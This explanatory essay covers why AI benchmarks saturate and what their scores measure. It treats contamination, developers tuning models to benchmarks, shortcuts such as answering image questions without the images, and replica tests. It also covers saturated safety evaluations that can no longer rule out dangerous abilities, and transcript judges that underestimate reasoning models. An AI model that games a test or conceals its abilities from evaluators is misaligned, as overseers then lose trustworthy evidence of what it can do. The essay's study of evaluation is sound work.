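# Why AI Benchmarks Are Solved So Quickly, and What Their Scores Measure

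## What a benchmark score is, and why a fast rise is ambiguous

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, photographs to label, chemistry exam questions or bugs to fix in a computer program. A program or a person marks the system's answers, and the score is usually a single number, such as 62% correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a new model, and much of the public argument about how fast AI is improving relies on them.

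Systems that do badly on a new benchmark often do very well on it soon afterwards. The best systems then all score about the same, close to the ceiling, which is the highest score achievable in practice, and their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call this saturation. The ceiling is often a little below 100% because some of the answers in the key are wrong. *Interpreting ECI*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks as saturated.

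If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 90% in eighteen months, AI systems may have become far more capable in general. Much of the rise could also come from how people built the test or how developers prepared for it. To distinguish these explanations, we first need to know how the score is produced.

### From an ability to a number

Nobody can measure "mathematical reasoning" directly, so benchmark builders measure something they can count instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give a short answer to a word problem. The metric is exact match, which means an answer counts only if it is the same as the one in the key. The score is the average over all the problems, and each step from the ability to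 the score leaves out part of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how benchmark builders look for questions that span a range of difficulty, are clearly answerable and have checkable answers. They rarely draw questions at random from everything the ability covers. This selection leaves out much of what people value in a skilled person, such as working out what the problem is or choosing between several decent solutions. Borrowed questions also carry over quirks from their source. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model that does well on AIME problems may still make mistakes with large numbers.

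The builders then write an answer key or, if the answers are software or proofs, a verifier, which is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is correct. A verifier for a computer program could be a unit test, which runs the code and checks the output. Keys and verifiers take little effort to use and grade consistently, but they don't check how the system reached its answer, so a system that gets the right number through bad reasoning still receives full marks. A correct answer may also receive no marks if it is in the wrong format.

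A benchmark's scoring format also affects its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared subject did.

An average score doesn't show which questions a system got wrong, so two models can both score 70% and fail on entirely different questions. The same percentage can also be good enough in one field and too low in another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy may be fine for sorting irises, but judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat calls for 99% or better.

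Luck also affects the average. Guessing at random gets about 25% on a test with four options per question. On a test of 100 questions, a model that would get 70% right in the long run can easily score from 61% to 79%.

### Whether the number stands for the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A driving exam with only a written part has low construct validity, because a candidate who knows the road signs can score well without being able to park. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted tests for things like personality that they could not check directly.

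AI has its own written driving exams. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asks which of them is strong. The correct option is that the question is not answerable. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that just reasons carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. So a developer that reports a better BBQ score may have built a better reasoner, with its prejudices unchanged. (One caution, which they raise themselves: their analysis does not subtract general ability, which may push up scores on many benchmarks at once.)

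How common is this sort of problem? The review by Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, is the broadest attempt at an answer. They started from 46,114 papers at six major machine-learning and language-technology conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded each paper against a fixed list of questions. The main counts were:

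| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses any random sampling of tasks | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions they found to be contested, meaning that experts disagree about what the word covers ("harmlessness" is typical). Since some benchmarks gave no definition at all, only about four in ten had one that most of the field would accept.

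These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release on their own. The lack of statistical tests is a serious problem when one model beats another by two points, but it matters little for a rise from 10% to 90%, which is far too big to be luck on any reasonably large test. For fast progress, the missing and contested definitions matter more, because they leave it unclear what the rising score measures. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where people stretch a result on "math problems" into one about "logical reasoning".

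Raji and colleagues had gone further in 2021, arguing that better design would not fix the most ambitious benchmarks, because no finite dataset can represent a general ability. Their paper's title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", opens onto the street.

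One critique of benchmarks that claim to measure general ability uses ImageNet and GLUE as its main examples. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Yet 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. GLUE is a suite of English-language tasks that its makers offered as a test of general language understanding. They chose the tasks without a guiding theory of language, by informally asking colleagues for ideas and cutting the 30 proposals down largely on practical grounds such as licensing. The critique argues that adding more material to such benchmarks would not help, and that builders should instead test concrete, well-scoped tasks and claim no more than those tasks show.

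A benchmark's finite size seems to be the weaker half of the argument. An opinion poll is finite too, but a thousand answers can be enough to learn something useful about a whole country, because the pollster knows what the population is and samples it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can sample them at random, and this is the stronger objection. It weakens claims like Microsoft's in 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, was "an important milestone toward general AI". But it doesn't settle whether the ability behind a rising score carries over to other tasks. Sometimes it might, and finding out requires testing the model on those tasks.

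### How a score can outrun the ability

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is like a student seeing the exam paper before the exam. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post test questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large early comparison of models, used the word more broadly to include training on other data of the same kind as the test. The narrower sense is more useful here because seeing the actual questions and practising on similar ones require different remedies.

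The usual remedy for contamination is a private test set, whose questions the benchmark's builders withhold from the public so that nobody can train a model on them. Developers can still train a model on similar public questions, just as students can practise on past exam papers.

That kind of practice is one form of benchmark-specific optimisation, meaning any work that raises the score on one benchmark more than it raises the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A student might learn that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually right, and models pick up similar shortcuts. shash42 reports in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that at least half of MMMU-Pro can be answered correctly without the images, though the benchmark is supposed to test pictures and text together. Developers who keep whatever changes raise the score will tend to keep such shortcuts too,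 even if they don't know the shortcuts exist.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful as a measure once people aim at it. A call centre that pays its staff for short calls will get them, but some callers will ring back the next day with the same problem. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the commonly quoted version, about a measure becoming a target, in 1997. In an article for software developers, Microsoft (2026) explains that high scores win customers, so model providers tune their training to the benchmarks customers watch. How much value a benchmark loses this way varies a lot. Training for a test can also build the skill it is meant to measure, just as a student who drills past papers for a year generally learns some mathematics.

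### Five explanations for a fast rise

Each case in the following chapters has the same five possible explanations, and all five can easily apply to a single benchmark at once.

1. General progress. AI systems became better at a wide range of things, including this one. The same systems should then also do better on fresh questions that nobody prepared for, and on related work outside the test.
2. Preparation for the test, through contamination or benchmark-specific optimisation. The telltale sign is a drop in scores when someone writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty.
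3. Choice of difficulty. The builders picked questions that were just out of reach of the models of the day, so scores started lower than the models' general ability would suggest.
4. Choice of ability. People build benchmarks for things that are easy to score. A good verifier is also a good training tool, because of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher reward. The abilities with benchmarks may then be the very ones that improve fastest.
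5. The shape of the scoring curve. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, and this alone can make steady improvement look sudden.

Selecting questions for difficulty can make scores rise even when models haven't improved. Many builders use adversarial filtering, which means they try out their questions on current models and keep only those the models get wrong. Suppose a builder writes 1,000 questions, the best available model answers 700 correctly, and the builder keeps the other 300. That model scores 0% on the resulting benchmark. A second model that would also have answered 70% of the original 1,000 correctly will score about 70% on the new benchmark if its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's.

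shash42, whose example this is, readily admits that the assumption is false. Models tend to fail on the same questions, and the 300 are probably harder on the whole than the 700. The real windfall is therefore smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero. GLUE's makers did something milder when they turned down tasks with "insufficient headroom", meaning tasks that left too little room for improvement.

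### The S-shaped scoring curve

The fifth explanation needs some arithmetic. Suppose that each AI system has a single number for its ability and each benchmark a single number for its difficulty, both on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate these to the score with a standard S-shaped function, the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

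The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, close to 0% when ability is far lower, and close to 100% when ability is far higher. The number *a* sets how steep the curve is in between.

We can find how much ability must grow to raise a score by rearranging the formula: a × (ability − difficulty) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The right-hand side is ln(1/9), about −2.2, at a score of 10%, and ln(9), about +2.2, at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.4/*a* units of ability. If ability grows by 2 units a year, that is 2.2 years when *a* is 1, and 1.1 years when *a* is 2.

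Here is the same thing year by year for two benchmarks of difficulty 6. Ability starts at 0 and grows at a constant rate.

| Year | Ability | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 8 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

There was no breakthrough in year three, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might well report one. The scores in that column barely change for two years, rise from 2% to 98% over the next two, and then level off.

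Real scores look roughly like this. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall scores on two large benchmarks followed something like an S-curve as models grew in scale. The exact formula isn't crucial. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well as an S-curve, and it also has a flat stretch, a climb and a plateau.

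The steepness depends mostly on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a system that can do one of them will soon do nearly all of them, and *a* is large. A mixture of very easy and very hard tasks makes the slope gentler and keeps the benchmark useful for longer. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives a hypothetical example using FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If 60 of them depend on one skill, a model that learns that skill gains 20 points at once, and the score alone can't distinguish this from a broad advance in mathematics.

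The time a score takes to climb from 10% to 90% is 4.4 divided by the product of *a* and the yearly gain in ability, so from one benchmark we can work out only that product. A climb of 2.2 years fits either a gentle curve (a = 1) with ability growing at 2 units a year or a steep curve (a = 4) with growth of half a unit a year. If scores on the next benchmark make the same climb in half the time, AI may be improving twice as fast, or the new test's curve may be twice as steep. Ho and colleagues warn that a string of benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead for this reason. The figure of 2 units a year is illustrative; on the scale they fitted to many benchmarks together, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

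Ability has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what "steady" growth means. One degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the thermometer, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. The S-curve therefore cannot show that ability grew steadily while a score climbed suddenly. It does show that a sudden climb in the score is not evidence of a sudden leap in ability. But it doesn't support the claim that nothing improved, because in the model a score rises from 10% to 90% only if ability rises by 4.4/a units, however long that takes.

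## How often benchmarks saturate, and what is lost when they do

The S-curve describes how scores rise on benchmarks that AI systems eventually solve, but some benchmarks may never be solved. Three surveys using different methods found that between about a third and a half of benchmarks, depending on the survey, had flattened out or passed a high score, although people who follow AI often talk as if every new test is solved within a year or two.

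### Sixty benchmarks and one index

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules, had a reasonably up-to-date leaderboard (a public table of scores) and appeared in at least five reports. To learn which kinds of benchmark last longest, they also added some of the kinds that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones, which brought the total to 60.

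They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near its ceiling and so close together that the differences could be noise. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, a benchmark has stagnated if five models are stuck at around 40%, and a new type of model might well pull away from them.

They turned this into an index, S, which runs from 0 to 1:

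R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that gap

S = exp(−R²)

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a result varies by chance. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1, and if they are two standard errors apart, S is 0.02. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

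The standard error depends on how many questions the test has. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the textbook formula with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 198 questions and the fifth-best scores 91%. If the sample size is taken as the square root of 198, about 14.1, the standard error of the gap is √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 14.1), or 9.9 percentage points. The 3-point gap is then 0.30 standard errors, and S is about 0.91, which is very high saturation. If all 198 questions count, the same scores give a standard error of 2.6 points and a gap of 1.14 standard errors, so S is about 0.28, in the "low" band.

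Akhtar and colleagues give the details for five real benchmarks. The last column below recalculates S from their figures with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, best to fifth | S as published | S with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
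| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

Only LiveBench stays in the high band, and it barely does. But counting every question isn't obviously right either. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the test seems to have little room left to measure improvement. Leaderboards also mix results from different prompts and settings, which adds noise that extra questions won't remove.

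When the researchers switched from the square root to the full count, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The order of the benchmarks barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). So the index ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well, but the headline figure of nearly half is much less reliable.

S also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, though its top models score only about 79% and its builders update it regularly to limit contamination. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnant rather than solved. Some of the other 28 benchmarks with high S ratings may be in the same position.

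### Age and secrecy

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant in the raw data. Age did come out as one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers put all the factors into a single statistical model. (The other was the number of questions, which is no great surprise, since more questions push S down by construction.)

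About two in five of the newer benchmarks had saturated less than two years after release, which is fast. But nearly half of the oldest ones had still not saturated five years or more after release, which is evidence against the idea that every benchmark saturates quickly.

Several supposed defences against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, held up better than others of similar age.

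Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test questions and those with private test sets, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy had kept all four from saturating, the difference would have missed the usual 5% cut-off for significance on a simple count, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60, of which 29 are saturated, would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

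Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible, but four benchmarks are too few to support the stronger claim that secrecy doesn't help. That claim also confuses preventing high scores with making them believable. Secrecy can't stop models from earning a high score, but it does make the score more believable.

### The benchmarks that drop out of the story

The main part of that sample includes only benchmarks that appeared in at least five developers' reports, so the survey covers tests that people kept using. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger sample of 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. The scores run from 2008 to mid-2021.

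A large share of the benchmarks seem to have attracted little interest. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. For language datasets first used in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. The website had captured only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned may just be poorly documented. Ott and colleagues still think many failed to catch on.

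Only 654 benchmarks had enough history for the researchers to study the shape of the climb, which meant at least five record scores spread over at least a year. These gave 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use several metrics, and a clustering program sorted them into three groups:

- 460 curves kept climbing.
- 378 rose early and then flattened.
- 241 lay flat for a long time and then jumped.

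About 35% of the curves show the quick rise and plateau of the popular account. Not all of these plateaus show a solved test, because a curve also flattens when the technology stops improving or researchers move on to something else. The data end before the current generation of chatbots, so they are little evidence of how quickly tests are solved now. They still show how much the curves varied and how few benchmarks leave a record that can be plotted.

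This creates a survivorship problem. A benchmark becomes famous when people work on it, and people prefer to work on benchmarks where they can report progress. Developers have little to announce if every model scores zero on a test, and there are no scores to plot if nobody runs it. Such tests are unlikely to appear on the popular charts that show AI overtaking people on one test after another, so the tests on those charts became famous partly because AI systems got better at them.

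We can't tell from the survey how many of the forgotten benchmarks were too hard, and most of them may simply have been obscure or badly made. Publicity and prestige seem to matter, however difficult the questions are. Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 neglected ones and found that 35% of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the neglected ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the others.

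Developers also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models score high on it, as Deveci and Ataman (2025) noticed in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. The paper covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report on their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had passed 80%. Of the 25 on which none had, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Because companies drop the benchmarks their models do well on, those in the latest announcements are harder as a set than all the benchmarks the companies have reported over time.

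By Deveci and Ataman's own counts, ten benchmarks released before 2025 were still unsolved, out of at most 37, or more than a quarter. Their conclusion that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025 therefore seems too strong.

Some needed tests have never been built. Ott and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs that compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the clinical benchmarks available. It found no benchmarks for the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administration.

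Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic benchmark as a text-only task that is easy to grade and that a human expert can do in a few hours, and calls this recipe obsolete. It argues that models still have plenty of room to improve on tests that relax any one of these conditions. In an informal experiment in May 2026, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each part. The top models got about 40%. Gaps like this can close quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a great deal of text at once, scores were below 40% before Claude Mythos reached 80%.

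Popular text benchmarks with short, checkable answers therefore tend to saturate quickly, but the surveys don't support the same claim about benchmarks in general.

### What a saturated test can no longer rule out

Someone who can't boil an egg can't run a restaurant kitchen, but boiling an egg doesn't show that they can, no matter how many eggs they boil.

Safety testing of AI relies on the same asymmetry. If a dangerous ability requires some simpler skill, and a model fails a test of that skill despite the testers' best efforts to help it succeed, then the model lacks the dangerous ability too. Once models pass the test, it no longer sets an upper limit on what they can do. A high score still shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that this is good news if the test is valid.

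Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's safety policy sets ability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. One is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had built tests to show that its models were still below this threshold, but it reported in the Opus 4.6 system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks, published at release) that the model had saturated most of them.

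In one test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. In another test, the model sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, above the threshold of 4-fold. It fell short on a few tests. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the complex test cases, below the required 90%. Anthropic described all its current cybersecurity tests as saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress.

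So Anthropic asked technical employees whether, with three months of better tools and scaffolding, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Of the 16 who answered, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then asked the other five to clarify their views. It reported that they had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as 0 of 16.

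METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the Anthropic risk report that relied on this survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The sample of 16 people was small, and the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who saw a 1% chance and a 45% chance would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording suggested the expected result, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one whose view was unclear.

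METR's own confidence came instead from its tests of the model and from months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from public use only arrives after release, too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity, estimates the cost of testing people on 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars, before counting the work of designing the tasks. Models might also master such tests before the builders finish them. METR's own task set was nearly saturated when the essay was written. The essay also finds problems with the alternatives.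 Experiments that measure how much AI helps people take months, outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff, and independent audits with access to company secrets are at an early stage. The author expects that, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models by mid-2027.

One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* is more optimistic, saying that we may be living through a golden age of benchmarking because capable models give tests much more to reveal. Both this view and the more pessimistic one can be right, since benchmarks may be showing more than ever about what models can do while becoming less able to show their limits.

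### Reading the solved answers

A saturated test still produces transcripts, which are full records of how a model worked through each task. Two models may reach the same correct answer in very different ways. For example, one might go straight to the bug in a program, while the other tries six wrong fixes first.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tested whether such differences reveal ability. The researchers simulated saturation with old results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all answered it correctly. They gave the prediction methods only correct answers to these easy questions, so the number of mistakes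 could not serve as a clue. The methods then had to predict each newer model's ability on the harder questions.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and compares the ability they show. Across 16 newer models and four subjects, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This is a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error, or about a 2.3-fold reduction in the typical error. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A forecast that assumed the usual rate of improvement would probably have been more accurate than this baseline.

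The gain was largest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. It was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The error also fell in science and mathematics, but those drops could have been due to chance. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or having a judge score them one at a time, did not significantly beat the baseline overall.

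Outside assessors may not see everything the judge needs. Developers of closed models often withhold the model's reasoning, and removing it from the transcripts made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even with all reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding on each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predictions also got no worse for models far more capable than any in the earlier group.

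The judge's ratings were badly wrong for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and first appeared in the study in early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error for these models was 6.20, against 0.24 for ordinary models from the same months. The judge had rated the reasoning models as much weaker than they were, and underestimates are the worst kind of error for anyone who hopes to recover an upper bound from transcripts.

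## ImageNet and GSM8K: giving old models a fresh version of the test

The most direct way to find out whether AI systems have learned an ability or only the test is to write new questions using the same method as the originals and compare the scores. A school that suspects its pupils saw an exam in advance can do the same by setting another of equal difficulty. Pupils who know the subject should do about as well as before, and those who memorised the answers should do worse.

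Comparing a model's scores on the old and new tests means little unless the tests are equally hard. Deveci and Ataman noticed that scores often drop when a more challenging benchmark replaces a solved one, but they could not tell whether the new questions were simply harder or contamination had inflated the old scores. A faithful replica of the old test should remove that doubt, but it is surprisingly difficult to make.

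### New photographs for old models

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced replicas of two image tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models to score well on the same test images. Many people suspected that some of the progress was overfitting, meaning that models had fit those particular images and would do worse on others.

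For the new ImageNet test, the team collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, and from about the same years. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked out the ones that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and its selection frequency was the share who picked it. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the team could choose 10,000 new ones with similar frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from the original source, and two graduate students labelled them, as students had done for the first set.

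They then tested models from about a decade of research, and every model lost accuracy. The drops were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Here are an early model and the best model on each test:

| Test | Model | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older than deep networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
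| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Comparing the models with each other suggests that the drops didn't come from overfitting. The later models had years more tuning behind them, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most on new images. Instead, they lost slightly less than the earlier models on ImageNet and much less on CIFAR-10. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones. The ranking of the models barely changed. In a straight-line fit across all the models, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

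Much of the slope's excess over 1 comes from the S-shaped scoring curve, rather than from models having improved more than their original scores showed. A model at 98% can gain at most 2 points, while the same model at 95% on a harder test can gain up to 5. If we convert the scores in the table to the ability scale behind that curve, assuming the same steepness for both tests, the gains on new images are about nine-tenths as large as the gains on old ones. That is still strong evidence that the progress was real.

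This argument does not rule out one kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it more likely that their new images were harder.

### Why the new images were harder

Two other versions of the new ImageNet test provided good evidence for this. All three versions used correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. On the version that matched the original selection frequencies, models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the old test. Models scored 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers picked most often. The choice of photographs therefore changed the average score by about 14 points, which is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks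 developed after AlexNet.

The main version was supposed to match the original test, but it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching that helps explain why, and illustrated it with coins. Suppose you have a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of ordinary ones, and you flip each coin ten times. About one ordinary coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Its record matches a trick coin's, but if you flip it ten more times, you will probably get about five heads.

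ImageNet's creators had already removed photographs that workers found confusing, but the new pool still contained plenty of them. Only about ten workers judged each new photograph, so some confusing ones got a high selection frequency by luck and ended up in the new test. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimated that correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. Overfitting that hurt every model equally could account for those 3.6 points, but hardly for the whole drop.

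### A second GSM8K

Language models raise a different worry, contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the set of school word problems. People wrote all 1,205 of the new problems without help from a language model.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. This check and a further quality check cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models tend to struggle with large numbers.

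They also checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models with training data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both.

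The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families lost points, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. The models that lost points could still do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

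To see whether memorisation explained the drops, the team measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to lose more points, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) There were clear exceptions. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained with rewards for good mathematical steps, was not especially likely to generate the test text. The Llemma models showed almost no overfitting, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.

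So contamination doesn't always inflate a score, and other things can inflate one too. *The Contamination Paradox* offers a simple explanation for the first point. How much of a test a model memorises depends on the model's size and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training error, relative to everything else it has to learn. A few leaked questions in an enormous amount of other text may therefore have hardly any effect.

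### When the model recites the test

The good result for leading models in 2024 doesn't hold for every later model. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent base models, which have been through the main stage of training on text but not the later stages that turn models into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. In one case, a model reproduced a typing error from the original, "examble".

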